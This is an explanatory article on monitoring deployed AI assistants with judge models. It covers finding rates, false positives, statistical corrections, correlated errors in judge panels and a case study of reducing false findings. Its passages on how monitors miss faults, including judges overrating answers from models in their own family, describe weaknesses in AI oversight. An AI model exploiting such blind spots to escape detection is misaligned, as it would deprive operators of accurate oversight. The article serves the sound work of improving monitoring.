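# Using a judge model to detect declining output quality in deployed AI systems

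## How a judge model monitors live outputs, and what a finding rate is

A judge model is an AI model that gives verdicts on another AI system's outputs. The term covers the model, its prompt and its settings, because changing any of them can change the verdicts. Companies use judge models before launch to compare versions of a system on prepared questions, and after launch to monitor the answers real users receive. To monitor live outputs, the operator takes a sample and the judge flags any outputs that break its written criteria. The finding rate is the share of sampled outputs that the judge flags. Operators track it from week to week and commonly interpret a rise as a decline in the system's quality.

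### Why a decline in live quality is hard to see

Most software failures leave something a machine can count, such as a server crash, a timed-out request or an error code. But when an assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a pair of shoes, the reply still arrives on time and in good grammar, and the server logs a success. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such events silent failures. The system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their relevance or safety deteriorates.

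Unlike test questions written before launch, live requests also come without known right answers. When a customer writes in about a lost parcel, for example, nobody has worked out the right reply in advance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this gap among the barriers to monitoring. It reports that correct labels for live outputs often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.

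User feedback only partly fills the gap. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes this feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. A customer who is confidently told the wrong return deadline has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the return, and by then the damage may be large. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support assistants at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. It argues that one poor interaction can erode trust and drive a customer away, and that in banking a single mishandled action can lose a significant sum.

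### From a conversation to a finding rate

Suppose a retailer's support assistant handles 40,000 conversations a week. It answers questions about orders and refunds, and it can take some actions itself, such as issuing a refund. Each conversation counts as one output.

The retailer first samples the traffic. Each conversation leaves a record, or trace, of the messages, the assistant's instructions and its tool calls (its uses of functions such as an order lookup). *Set up production monitoring*, a guide for customers of the data-platform company Databricks, recommends running safety checks on every trace and expensive judges on 5% to 20% of them. The retailer takes a random 5%, or 2,000 conversations a week, so that the share the judge flags is an estimate of the share it would flag in all the traffic. Microsoft (2026) offers a sampler that instead picks the most "signal-rich" interactions.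 That helps a team find problems to fix, but conversations chosen for looking suspicious can't provide this estimate.

The judge then receives the sampled output with some amount of context. It can assess tone and clarity from the reply alone. If it also has the customer's request, it can check whether the reply answers the question, and if it has the sources and tool records, it can check whether the answer is true. The judge prompt printed in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes nearly all of this context: the assistant's instructions and company policy, the goal of the scenario, the available tools, the full conversation, and any evidence of tool use from a rule-based checker.

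The judge receives the output along with a rubric, the written criteria that the operator wants it to apply. Under that same prompt, the judge flags an assistant for a false claim of action only if it claimed to have done something in the real world without a matching successful tool call earlier in the conversation. The judge also classifies each conversation as a success, a partial success, a failure, a correct transfer to a human, or a correct statement that the request was out of scope. It must hold the assistant only to information the assistant could see at the time. The retailer's rubric is shorter. Its judge checks whether the assistant contradicted the order records or the returns policy, claimed an action it never performed, left the question unanswered, or failed to transfer a customer who had asked for a person.

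For each item, the judge records a verdict and a reason. A finding is a verdict that an output has a fault, and it may be wrong. In *SkillForge* (2026), a study of cloud technical support, the judge records its verdict, the core action in a human expert's reply, the action the assistant took, and a brief justification for the reviewer. Some judges give a score first. The evaluators in Microsoft's *Automated evaluation with cloud evaluators* return a score from 1 to 5, a pass or fail label based on a threshold (3 by default), and an explanation. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends pass/fail verdicts or side-by-side comparisons as more reliable. Anthropic advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information. The operator must then decide whether those outputs count as judged.

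Now the operator can aggregate. The finding rate is the share of judged outputs with at least one finding in a given period:

finding rate = judged outputs with at least one finding ÷ all judged outputs

A conversation with two findings counts once. In the first week, the judge marks 115 of the retailer's 2,000 sampled conversations, a finding rate of 5.75%. The next week it marks 130, or 6.5%. The rate has risen by 0.75 percentage points, a relative increase of about 13%. If the sample is representative, that is about 300 more conversations with findings across all 40,000.

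An alert goes off when the finding rate crosses a set level. The retailer chose 6%, so the second week triggers an alert. Choosing this level is hard. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all, and Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the open gaps. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance*, a best-practice page from Amazon's cloud business, advises alerts both on threshold violations and on persistent negative trends, rather than single dips.

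The last step is human review. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency. Its developers base decisions on totals per application, but they don't change the assistant's document collection because of a single verdict until a person has confirmed it. However, reviewers who read only the findings never see the faults the judge missed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) avoids this by sampling about 300 items a week from across the judge's decisions. At least three people label each item, and the majority label is treated as correct. Other designs involve people only later. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes one that automatically suspends the monitored model when judge scores fall below a set level, pending a new evaluation.

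### What a finding rate is not

The retailer wants to know the fault rate, the share of outputs that are actually faulty by the operator's standard. Nobody observes this rate directly on live traffic, so the retailer uses the finding rate as a proxy.

Many dashboards show an average score instead of a finding rate, and one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a judge scores outputs from 1 to 5 and anything below 3 counts as a finding. If every output drops from 5 to 4, the average falls by a full point but the finding rate stays at zero. If a hundred outputs all score 4, and then 75 of them rise to 5 while 25 fall to 1, the average is still 4 but the finding rate has risen from zero to 25%. The sample alert in Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* uses an average, and goes off when the average score for task success stays below 0.8 for 30 minutes. An average like this gives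 the same information as a finding rate only if every score is either 0 or 1 and 0 counts as a finding, in which case the finding rate is one minus the average.

Unlike a finding rate, a pass rate on a fixed test set measures how many of the same prepared cases a system still handles after each change. Anthropic says such regression tests should pass nearly 100% of the time, so a drop signals that something is broken. Because the cases don't change, harder questions can't explain the drop. But users also ask things that the cases don't cover. Test sets of this kind often hold little more than a hundred examples, according to hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), a practitioner's answer, and teams can check many of them with plain code. Live traffic usually has no reference answers, so teams rely more on judge models there. Microsoft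 lists evaluating sampled live traffic and running scheduled evaluations on test datasets as separate activities.

A real-time filter sits between the system and the user and can block an output before anyone reads it, whereas a monitoring judge works afterwards. MLflow's *Production Tracing and Monitoring* explains that judges in this open-source toolkit run in the background without holding up the application. By the default in MLflow's *Automatic Evaluation*, a trace becomes eligible for judging only five minutes after it starts, when the customer already has the answer. A filter's mistake can withhold a good reply from someone who needed it, while a judge's mistaken finding takes up some of a reviewer's time and slightly raises the finding rate.

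### The case for the practice, and who recommends it

Cost is the plainest argument for using a judge model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) prices a call to a strong judge at $0.00156 and a call to a cheap one at $0.000195, assuming about 600 tokens (word fragments) of input and 30 of output. At the strong judge's price, the retailer's weekly sample costs $3.12, and judging all 40,000 conversations would cost about $62. Support conversations with tool records attached run longer than 600 tokens, but even at ten times the price, the sample would cost about $31. A person who needs three minutes per conversation would spend 100 hours on the sample and 2,000 hours on all the conversations.

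A judge model can also work faster than human annotators. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared human annotators and a judge built on GPT-4o with an expert auditor, using the same yes-or-no criteria on 522 support cases. The judge was about 15 times faster than the annotators and came closer to the auditor's labels on almost every measure. The task was narrow, checking notes against the conversation they summarised, so the result applies best to similarly factual rubrics. Monitoring can also run around the clock. The loop in Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* typically samples, judges and reports every ten minutes.

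Without a judge model, often nobody reads the live outputs at all. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that few organisations have reliable ways of assessing live output quality beyond error rates and response times. Even an imperfect judge that reads 2,000 conversations a week is a large improvement on that, because reviewers can at least use its findings to decide where to look.

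The strongest recommendations come from companies that sell this kind of monitoring. AWS, which made its own product generally available in March 2026, advises continuous judge scoring of live samples, backed by periodic human review. It rates the risk of not evaluating continuously as high. Google, in *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, also urges customers to keep running the measures they built in development on live traffic.

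Anthropic's guide is more cautious and does not expressly prescribe a judge on live traffic. It deals mostly with tests before launch, and it describes model-based graders as flexible and scalable but says human experts must calibrate them. It treats production monitoring as one layer among several, alongside user feedback and weekly reading of transcripts, and lists the lack of ground truth for grading as a drawback. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, which draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, does not expressly prescribe a live judge either. It finds wide agreement that deployed systems need monitoring, but calls the methods for it "nascent". It mentions judge models only in a participant's question about how they fit with human annotation.

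There is little direct evidence that monitoring works in live use. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

### "Findings rose, so quality fell"

According to Li, teams usually treat the judge as a fixed yardstick, so "a falling score means a falling product". Google similarly promises customers that if they score local experiments and live traffic consistently, a drift in production points to a change in the agent and not in the measurement. By the same reasoning, more findings mean lower quality, so the retailer concludes that its assistant has got worse when marked conversations rise from 115 to 130.

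That conclusion needs four conditions.

Finding rates from different weeks can be compared only if the judge's accuracy has stayed constant, though it need not be perfect. Both its sensitivity (the share of faulty outputs it marks as faulty) and its false-positive rate (the share of sound outputs it marks as faulty) must be unchanged. Precision, the share of findings that are real faults, is a separate quantity. Accuracy can change in two ways. A judge change is a change in the judge's model, prompt or settings that alters its verdicts on the same outputs. Loss of fit means that an unchanged judge becomes less accurate because the outputs it reads have changed. Operators can detect a judge change by having the current judge regularly re-score an anchor set, which is a fixed set of human-labelled outputs.

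The judged work must also be comparable in case mix, which is its make-up by kind, size and difficulty. If the second week followed a holiday sale, and the assistant handled more disputed refunds and fewer requests for a tracking number, the finding rate could rise even though the assistant had not become worse at either task.

The rise has to be larger than chance would be likely to produce. Each week's 2,000 conversations are a random sample of 40,000, and two samples from identical traffic would rarely produce exactly the same count.

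The findings must also correspond to faults that matter. A rubric can give a missing greeting the same weight as a refund that the assistant promised but never issued, even though fifteen more findings of missing greetings would mean about the same quality of service for the retailer's customers.

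## What share of findings are real faults

In the retailer's first week, the judge marked 115 of 2,000 sampled conversations as faulty, some of them wrongly. The share that contained a real fault depends on the judge's accuracy and on how rare faults are.

### The finding-rate identity

Suppose 1% of the retailer's conversations are faulty. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. A sample of 2,000 conversations would contain 20 faulty ones and 1,980 sound ones. The judge would mark 16 of the faulty conversations and 99 of the sound ones, making 115 findings, or 5.75% of the sample.

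The same sum works for any judge in any week, because every marked output is either faulty or sound:

finding rate = sensitivity × fault rate + false-positive rate × (1 − fault rate)

The formula is older than AI judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, derives it for judge models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does the same and builds on a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

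If the fault rate doubles to 2%, the sample holds 40 faulty conversations and 1,960 sound ones. The judge marks 32 of the faulty ones and 98 of the sound ones. That is 130 findings, or 6.5% of the sample, the same rate the retailer saw in its second week. The finding rate rose by only about an eighth, even though twice as many customers got a faulty answer.

If the fault rate instead stayed at 1% and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6%, the judge would mark 16 faulty conversations and about 119 sound ones. The finding rate would be 6.7%, which is a larger rise even though the assistant had not declined. A false-positive rate of 5.76% would produce the 130 findings.

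| What happened | Fault rate | False-positive rate | Findings in 2,000 | Finding rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 1% | 5% | 115 | 5.75% | 14% |
| Faults double | 2% | 5% | 130 | 6.5% | 25% |
| Judge marks more sound outputs | 1% | 6% | 135 | 6.7% | 12% |
| Faults double, judge marks fewer sound outputs | 2% | 4% | 110 | 5.5% | 29% |

Sensitivity is 80% in every row. The case in the last row is the dangerous one for the retailer, because faults have doubled without triggering the 6% alert.

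At these fault rates, changes in sensitivity affect the finding rate much less than changes in the false positive rate do. A judge that caught all 20 faulty conversations would add only four findings to the first week's total. Because 99% of the sample is sound, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 0.99 points to the finding rate, while raising sensitivity by one point adds 0.01.

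The finding rate can also be well above or below the fault rate. Lee and colleagues show that raw judge rates overstate rare outcomes and understate common ones. The retailer's judge overstates fault rates below 20%, and the true rate is likely to be far lower than that. A judge that misses most faults and seldom marks a sound output reports too low a rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines such a judge, which checked live agents that handle customer transactions and caught roughly a fifth of the fault patterns. At that sensitivity, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed false positive rate. A reported rate of zero gives almost no information about the true rate, because a judge that never marks anything would report the same.

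### Most findings are false when faults are rare

Precision follows from the same quantities:

precision = sensitivity × fault rate ÷ finding rate

In the first week, 16 of the 115 findings are real, a precision of 14%. The judge correctly classifies 80% of the faulty conversations and 95% of the sound ones. But sound conversations outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of sound conversations it wrongly flags far outnumber the faulty ones it catches.

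So precision can change while the judge stays the same. When faults double, precision rises from 14% to 25%, and an operator who treated it as a grade for the judge would conclude that the judge had improved when the assistant had got worse. Precision can still help the operator work out whether the assistant or the judge changed. About 32 of the 130 findings are real if faults doubled in the second week, but only about 16 are if the judge marked more conversations that had no fault. A careful person who read all 130 would have a good chance of telling which had happened.

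Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked the same 1,000 responses for policy violations, of which there were 83. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly marked 15% of the other responses, producing 196 findings with a precision of 32%. The second caught 57% and wrongly marked 8%, which gave 116 findings with a precision of 41%. Their finding rates were 19.6% and 11.6%, compared with a true rate of 8.3%. On traffic with a fault rate of 1%, even the more precise judge would be right in only about 7% of its findings.

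The problem is worst for very rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe what users write, not faults in the replies, but the same arithmetic applies to rare faults. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, "even small differences in how we measure them" can significantly change the reported numbers. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

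OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if a detector caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the other messages, about half of its flags would be wrong. An increase in its false-positive rate to 0.02% would then raise the reported rate by half, even with no change in users. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods mature. Because the relevant conversations are so rare, it supplements measurements of real usage by testing its models on deliberately difficult conversations before release.

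### The argument for reading the trend anyway

An operator could accept all of this and still defend the weekly chart. The retailer wants to know whether service is getting worse, and for that it may not need to know how many findings are real. If sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same in both weeks, subtracting one week's identity from the other's gives

change in finding rate = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × change in fault rate

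For the retailer, the multiplier is 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.75, so a rise of one percentage point in the fault rate raises the finding rate by 0.75 points. The multiplier is positive for any judge that marks faulty outputs more often than sound ones, so the finding rate rises and falls with the fault rate. If the judge is imperfect, the multiplier is less than one, so the finding rate changes by less than the fault rate does.

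Collot and colleagues make this argument for comparisons between models and describe the judge as a "linear filter". The multiplier is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. They recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy led to the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. By this standard, the less precise of their two judges is better, with a J of 0.61 against 0.49. It would show a change in the fault rate more clearly, but it would give reviewers many more false findings to read.

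This is a good argument, and it doesn't require an especially accurate judge, but it applies only to changes measured in percentage points. When the retailer's fault rate doubled, its finding rate rose by only 13% in relative terms, because the judge also marks 5% of sound conversations every week, and these are counted in the findings both before and after the increase.

Ratios between groups stay roughly correct only if false positives are negligible. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this condition. Its judge looked for answers aligned with the Chinese state's positions, and in a check against human raters it produced at most three false positives in 200. The judge missed many true cases, so the researchers treat their overall rate of 10.91% as a minimum. They argue that ratios between groups are still roughly correct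 because the judge's sensitivity is the same for each group and cancels out. Whether a false-positive rate is negligible depends on the fault rate. A false-positive rate of 1.5% does little harm when about 11% of answers are positive, but at the retailer's fault rate of 1% it would produce more false findings than real ones.

The weak point is the assumption that the judge's accuracy is constant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower, and another scored it 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics,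 where judge quality differed less between the two models, they were practically tied, but the judges still scored Gemma about four points lower.

Fiedler compared two models at the same time, while the retailer compares its assistant's answers from two different times. But if the retailer replaces the assistant's underlying model in between, it is also comparing two models, with the same judge and the same kind of question.

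Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found one reason why a judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it grades. They used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. If a retailer moved to an assistant more closely related to its judge, the finding rate could therefore fall because the judge missed more of the assistant's mistakes.

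### MagicSchool: fewer findings, more faults found

The fullest public account of false findings in a working system comes from MagicSchool, whose AI products for schools serve millions of teachers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the company's monitoring programme and covers 21 judges, each with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise, a false factual claim or a reply that breaks off halfway. Each judge returns pass or fail with a reason, and analysts then use the findings to decide whether the product needs to change.

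Over six months the programme made 2.5 million evaluations and produced 140,000 findings, or 5.6%. The team had another judge model re-examine every one of these findings, and in 94% of cases it failed to corroborate the fault. This doesn't prove that 94% were false, since the checking model makes mistakes too. But suppose it was poor enough to confirm only half of the real faults, and never confirmed a false one. Real faults would still make up just 12% of the findings. (The team had also seen one judge's pass rate collapse in a day after a vendor upgraded the model behind it.)

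MagicSchool applied three remedies, in a different combination for each judge.

It ran the same judge on each output up to five times, one run at a time, and recorded a failure only if every run returned one. It stopped at the first pass. Most outputs passed on the first run, so the average number of calls stayed close to one. Outputs with split verdicts went to a separate, lower-priority list.

The team also chose the judge model to suit the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 did best on checklist-like structural and mathematical checks. One judge used the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. The team picked the model and the number of runs together because the best model often depended on the number of runs.

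The team also softened the rubrics. Some now required the failure to be unambiguous, and some required it to dominate the whole response. For 11 judges, the team rewrote checklists so that no single item could trigger a failure. Long checklists tend to produce false positives. If a rubric has ten triggers and each misfires independently on 0.5% of sound outputs, the judge misfires on almost 5% of them. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, for instance, a response failed if it contained three praising phrases in a short span, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections. The new rubric requires at least five, and the praise must also be the main substance of the response and unmistakably excessive on a careful first reading.

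Any of these changes could have made the judges mark fewer replies by missing real faults, so the team used two pools of test cases. They used the benchmark pool to measure how often a judge marks anything. It holds 2,482 invented requests, most of them designed to be difficult, with ordinary replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that nobody labelled in advance. They used the severe pool to check that a more lenient judge still catches the worst failures. It holds 570 cases that the team built to contain an unmistakable failure, each confirmed by a human reviewer. Judges for critical matters such as student safety had to catch every severe case in their share of the pool before the team would deploy them.

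| On the same 2,482 benchmark cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 4,002 | 88 |
| Cases with at least one finding | 2,086 | 72 |
| Finding rate | 84% | 2.9% |
| Findings confirmed as real faults | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The judges reviewed the same replies before and after the changes, but the finding rate fell from 84% to 2.9% while the number of confirmed faults rose. Anyone looking only at the finding rate would have wrongly reported a large improvement in the product. On the severe pool, all 21 judges caught every case after the changes. Before the changes, the weakest judge, which checks mathematics, had caught 73%. The team had added stricter wording to nine rubrics for the failures it most wanted to catch, which helps explain how the judges found more faults while reporting far fewer findings.

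The rise in real faults from 24 to 43 is less certain than the fall in findings. The team audited the 4,002 earlier findings using both fixed rules and human assessment, but read all 88 later ones by hand. If the rules wrongly dismissed 19 real faults, the rise would disappear. The paper also describes 20 findings from the judge that checks for incomplete answers as false in the main text but as real in a table caption. The total of 43 is consistent only with the main text, because adding those 20 to the 30 confirmed cases of broken or truncated replies would already give 50.

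MagicSchool also had no held-out test set. It tuned its judges against the same 2,482 cases it reports results on, so the judges may be noisier on new material. All the cases are synthetic. MagicSchool had earlier included random samples of real traffic, but they contained too few failures to affect the measurements.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests that judges can raise far more false alarms on real cases than on constructed ones. In its tests, judges checked AI-written clinical notes for missing facts. One method wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean notes in a constructed benchmark and 22.4% of the apparently clean notes from real use. For another method, the rate rose from 6.2% to 44.2%. The human check may have missed omissions in some of the real notes, so the true increase may be smaller. MagicSchool's severe pool contains only flagrant failures, so a perfect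 score on it doesn't show how many moderate faults the softened judges now miss.

### What a panel of judges buys and costs

MagicSchool's repeated runs are a simple form of judge panel, which combines several verdicts on one output into one. If a single run wrongly marks a share f of sound outputs as faulty, and the errors of different runs are independent, then k runs will all wrongly mark the same sound output with probability f^k. Under that assumption, requiring three runs to agree would cut the retailer's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.0125%, and its false findings from 99 a week to about one a month.

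The same rule lowers sensitivity. If three independent runs each had a sensitivity of 80%, all three would mark a faulty conversation only 51% of the time. A panel that requires all three to agree would therefore catch about 10 of the week's 20 faults, compared with 16 for a single run.

In practice, errors tend to repeat across runs. A judge that misreads the returns policy will misread it every time. Suppose the 5% arises because the judge flags 4% of sound conversations on every run and a further 2% half the time, at random. Requiring all three runs to flag a conversation removes most of the errors in the second group but none in the first, so the false-positive rate falls only to 4.25%.

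Repeating a judge's runs can establish its usual verdict, but that verdict may be wrong. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with settings meant to minimise randomness. All ten verdicts agreed for 80% of the prompts, so repetition could not have corrected any mistakes on those. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three runs, and reaching 95% took 11.

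In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran individual judges repeatedly on 419 deliberately tricky comparisons and calculated how strongly the errors of different runs were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax family. With the smallest Qwen3 judge, a majority vote of five runs raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

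If one run wrongly marks a sound output as faulty with probability f, and the correlation between runs is ρ, then two runs both make that mistake with probability f² + ρ × f × (1 − f). At f = 5% and ρ = 0.7, that is 3.6%, compared with 0.25% for independent runs. The statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted gives a 3.0% chance that three runs all make the mistake. The table applies that model to the retailer's first week and assumes that the correlation is the same for faulty and sound conversations.

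| Rule for recording a finding | Sound conversations marked | Faulty conversations marked (of 20) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 99 | 16 | 14% |
| Three runs, all must mark it, independent errors | 0.2 | 10.2 | 98% |
| Three runs, all must mark it, correlation 0.7 | 59 | 14.5 | 20% |
| Three runs, any one can mark it, correlation 0.7 | 144 | 17.4 | 11% |

At that correlation, a panel of three removes about 40% of the false findings. If the errors were independent, it would remove nearly all of them. When MagicSchool kept the rubrics fixed for three of its critical judges and moved from one run to three, findings on the benchmark also fell by about 40% on average. Judging by its records, rubric changes were the main cause of the overall gain. The judge for reading level went from marking 11.28% of cases to none without a panel.

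In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether using different models makes errors less alike. The study used nine leading models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

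The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise the result above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. In two similar tests with other sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Choosing models from different suppliers did not help much, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

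All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. The 9.1% rate is the most useful result for an operator who plans to act only on unanimous findings.

Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, and the majority label is a debatable standard of truth for those pairs. But the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task of choosing the better of two answers. None of the tasks involved checking a long support conversation against company records, so the exact figures may not apply to that work.

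Other work finds the same pattern. On one leaderboard studied by Kim and colleagues, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better judges may not make a panel more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to tell which one.

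The voting rule decides which kind of error a panel reduces. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied panels that had to be unanimous to accept an output, the reverse of MagicSchool's rule. Six open models each wrote one database query for each of 82 tasks, and the researchers ran the 492 queries on ten test databases to establish which were correct. The same six models then judged the queries in every possible panel of one to six members. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the faulty ones. Panels of two or three did slightly better. Panels of four or five accepted few faulty queries but rejected more of the correct ones.

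Both the choice of models and the number of models on a panel mattered. Five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every task, so the sample contained few faulty queries and the rates for them are rough. Applied to monitoring, this rule would record a finding whenever any single judge reported a fault. It suits a check in front of a live database, where a bad query does damage and a good query rejected by mistake only goes to a person for review. On the retailer's sample, it would catch one or two more faults a week but add about 45 false findings.

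The finding-rate identity still holds for a panel with fixed members, settings and voting rule, but with the panel's sensitivity and false-positive rate in place of the single judge's. Switching to a panel partway through a series therefore counts as changing the judge. If the retailer began counting a finding only when three runs agreed, and the correlation between runs was 0.7, its finding rate would fall from 5.75% to about 3.7% with no change in the assistant. Its 6% alert would no longer go off even if the fault rate tripled.

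## Estimating the true fault rate with human labels

If people label some of the outputs that the judge has read, the operator can measure how often the judge is wrong and correct the finding rate. This gives an estimate of the true fault rate with a margin of error, which can be very wide when faults are rare.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The simplest correction is Rogan and Gladen's 1978 screening-test method, which solves the finding-rate identity for the fault rate:

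fault rate = (finding rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the retailer's second week, the finding rate was 6.5%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the formula gives an estimated true fault rate of 1.5 ÷ 75, or 2%.

The retailer has to estimate both accuracy figures, and the estimated fault rate depends much more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. If the false-positive rate is really 4%, the estimated fault rate is 3.3%, but if it is really 6%, the estimate is 0.7%. Above 6.5%, the formula gives a negative number, which the retailer would have to report as zero. Changing the sensitivity figure from 70% to 90% only lowers the estimate from 2.3% to 1.8%.

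So most of the labelling effort goes into the false-positive rate, which the retailer measures on outputs that people have found to be sound. The usual sample-size formula gives the number needed to pin it down to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,800 labelled sound outputs

At three minutes each, that is about 90 hours of reading. Getting to within half a point would take four times as long.

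Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected estimate. (They estimate the share of correct answers, so "sensitivity" in their paper means the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.) In terms of faults, the variance of the estimate is

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

Here r is the finding rate among n judged outputs, θ is the fault rate, f is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ sound outputs, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ faulty ones. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate.

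Suppose the retailer has labels for 1,800 sound and 50 faulty conversations. With 2,000 judged conversations, its estimate is 2% plus or minus 2 points, so the true rate could be close to zero or almost 4%. Judging all 40,000 conversations narrows the margin to 1.4 points. Further judging would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels. With the same uncertainty in the measured rates, the interval would be two and a half times as wide if sensitivity exceeded the false-positive rate by 30 points instead of 75, because the divisor would be smaller.

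When their assumptions hold, the corrected intervals contain the true value about as often as intended. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 accuracy levels. At all but a few levels, intervals around the raw judge score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then estimated how often users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, preferred each of six models. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

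### When people should just label outputs directly

A retailer that can pay for 1,850 labels could instead draw 1,850 conversations at random, have people read them, and report the share that are faulty. At a fault rate of 2%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, less than half that of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the same number of labels plus 40,000 judge verdicts.

Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. With many labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the correction has the smaller variance only if

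θ(1 − θ) > [(1 − θ) × f(1 − f) + θ × s(1 − s)] ÷ (s − f)²

For the retailer, the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.088, so the correction has about four and a half times the variance of plain human labelling. The judge's false-positive rate would have to fall below 1% for the correction to have the lower variance. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues placed on this map using Chatbot Arena data met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

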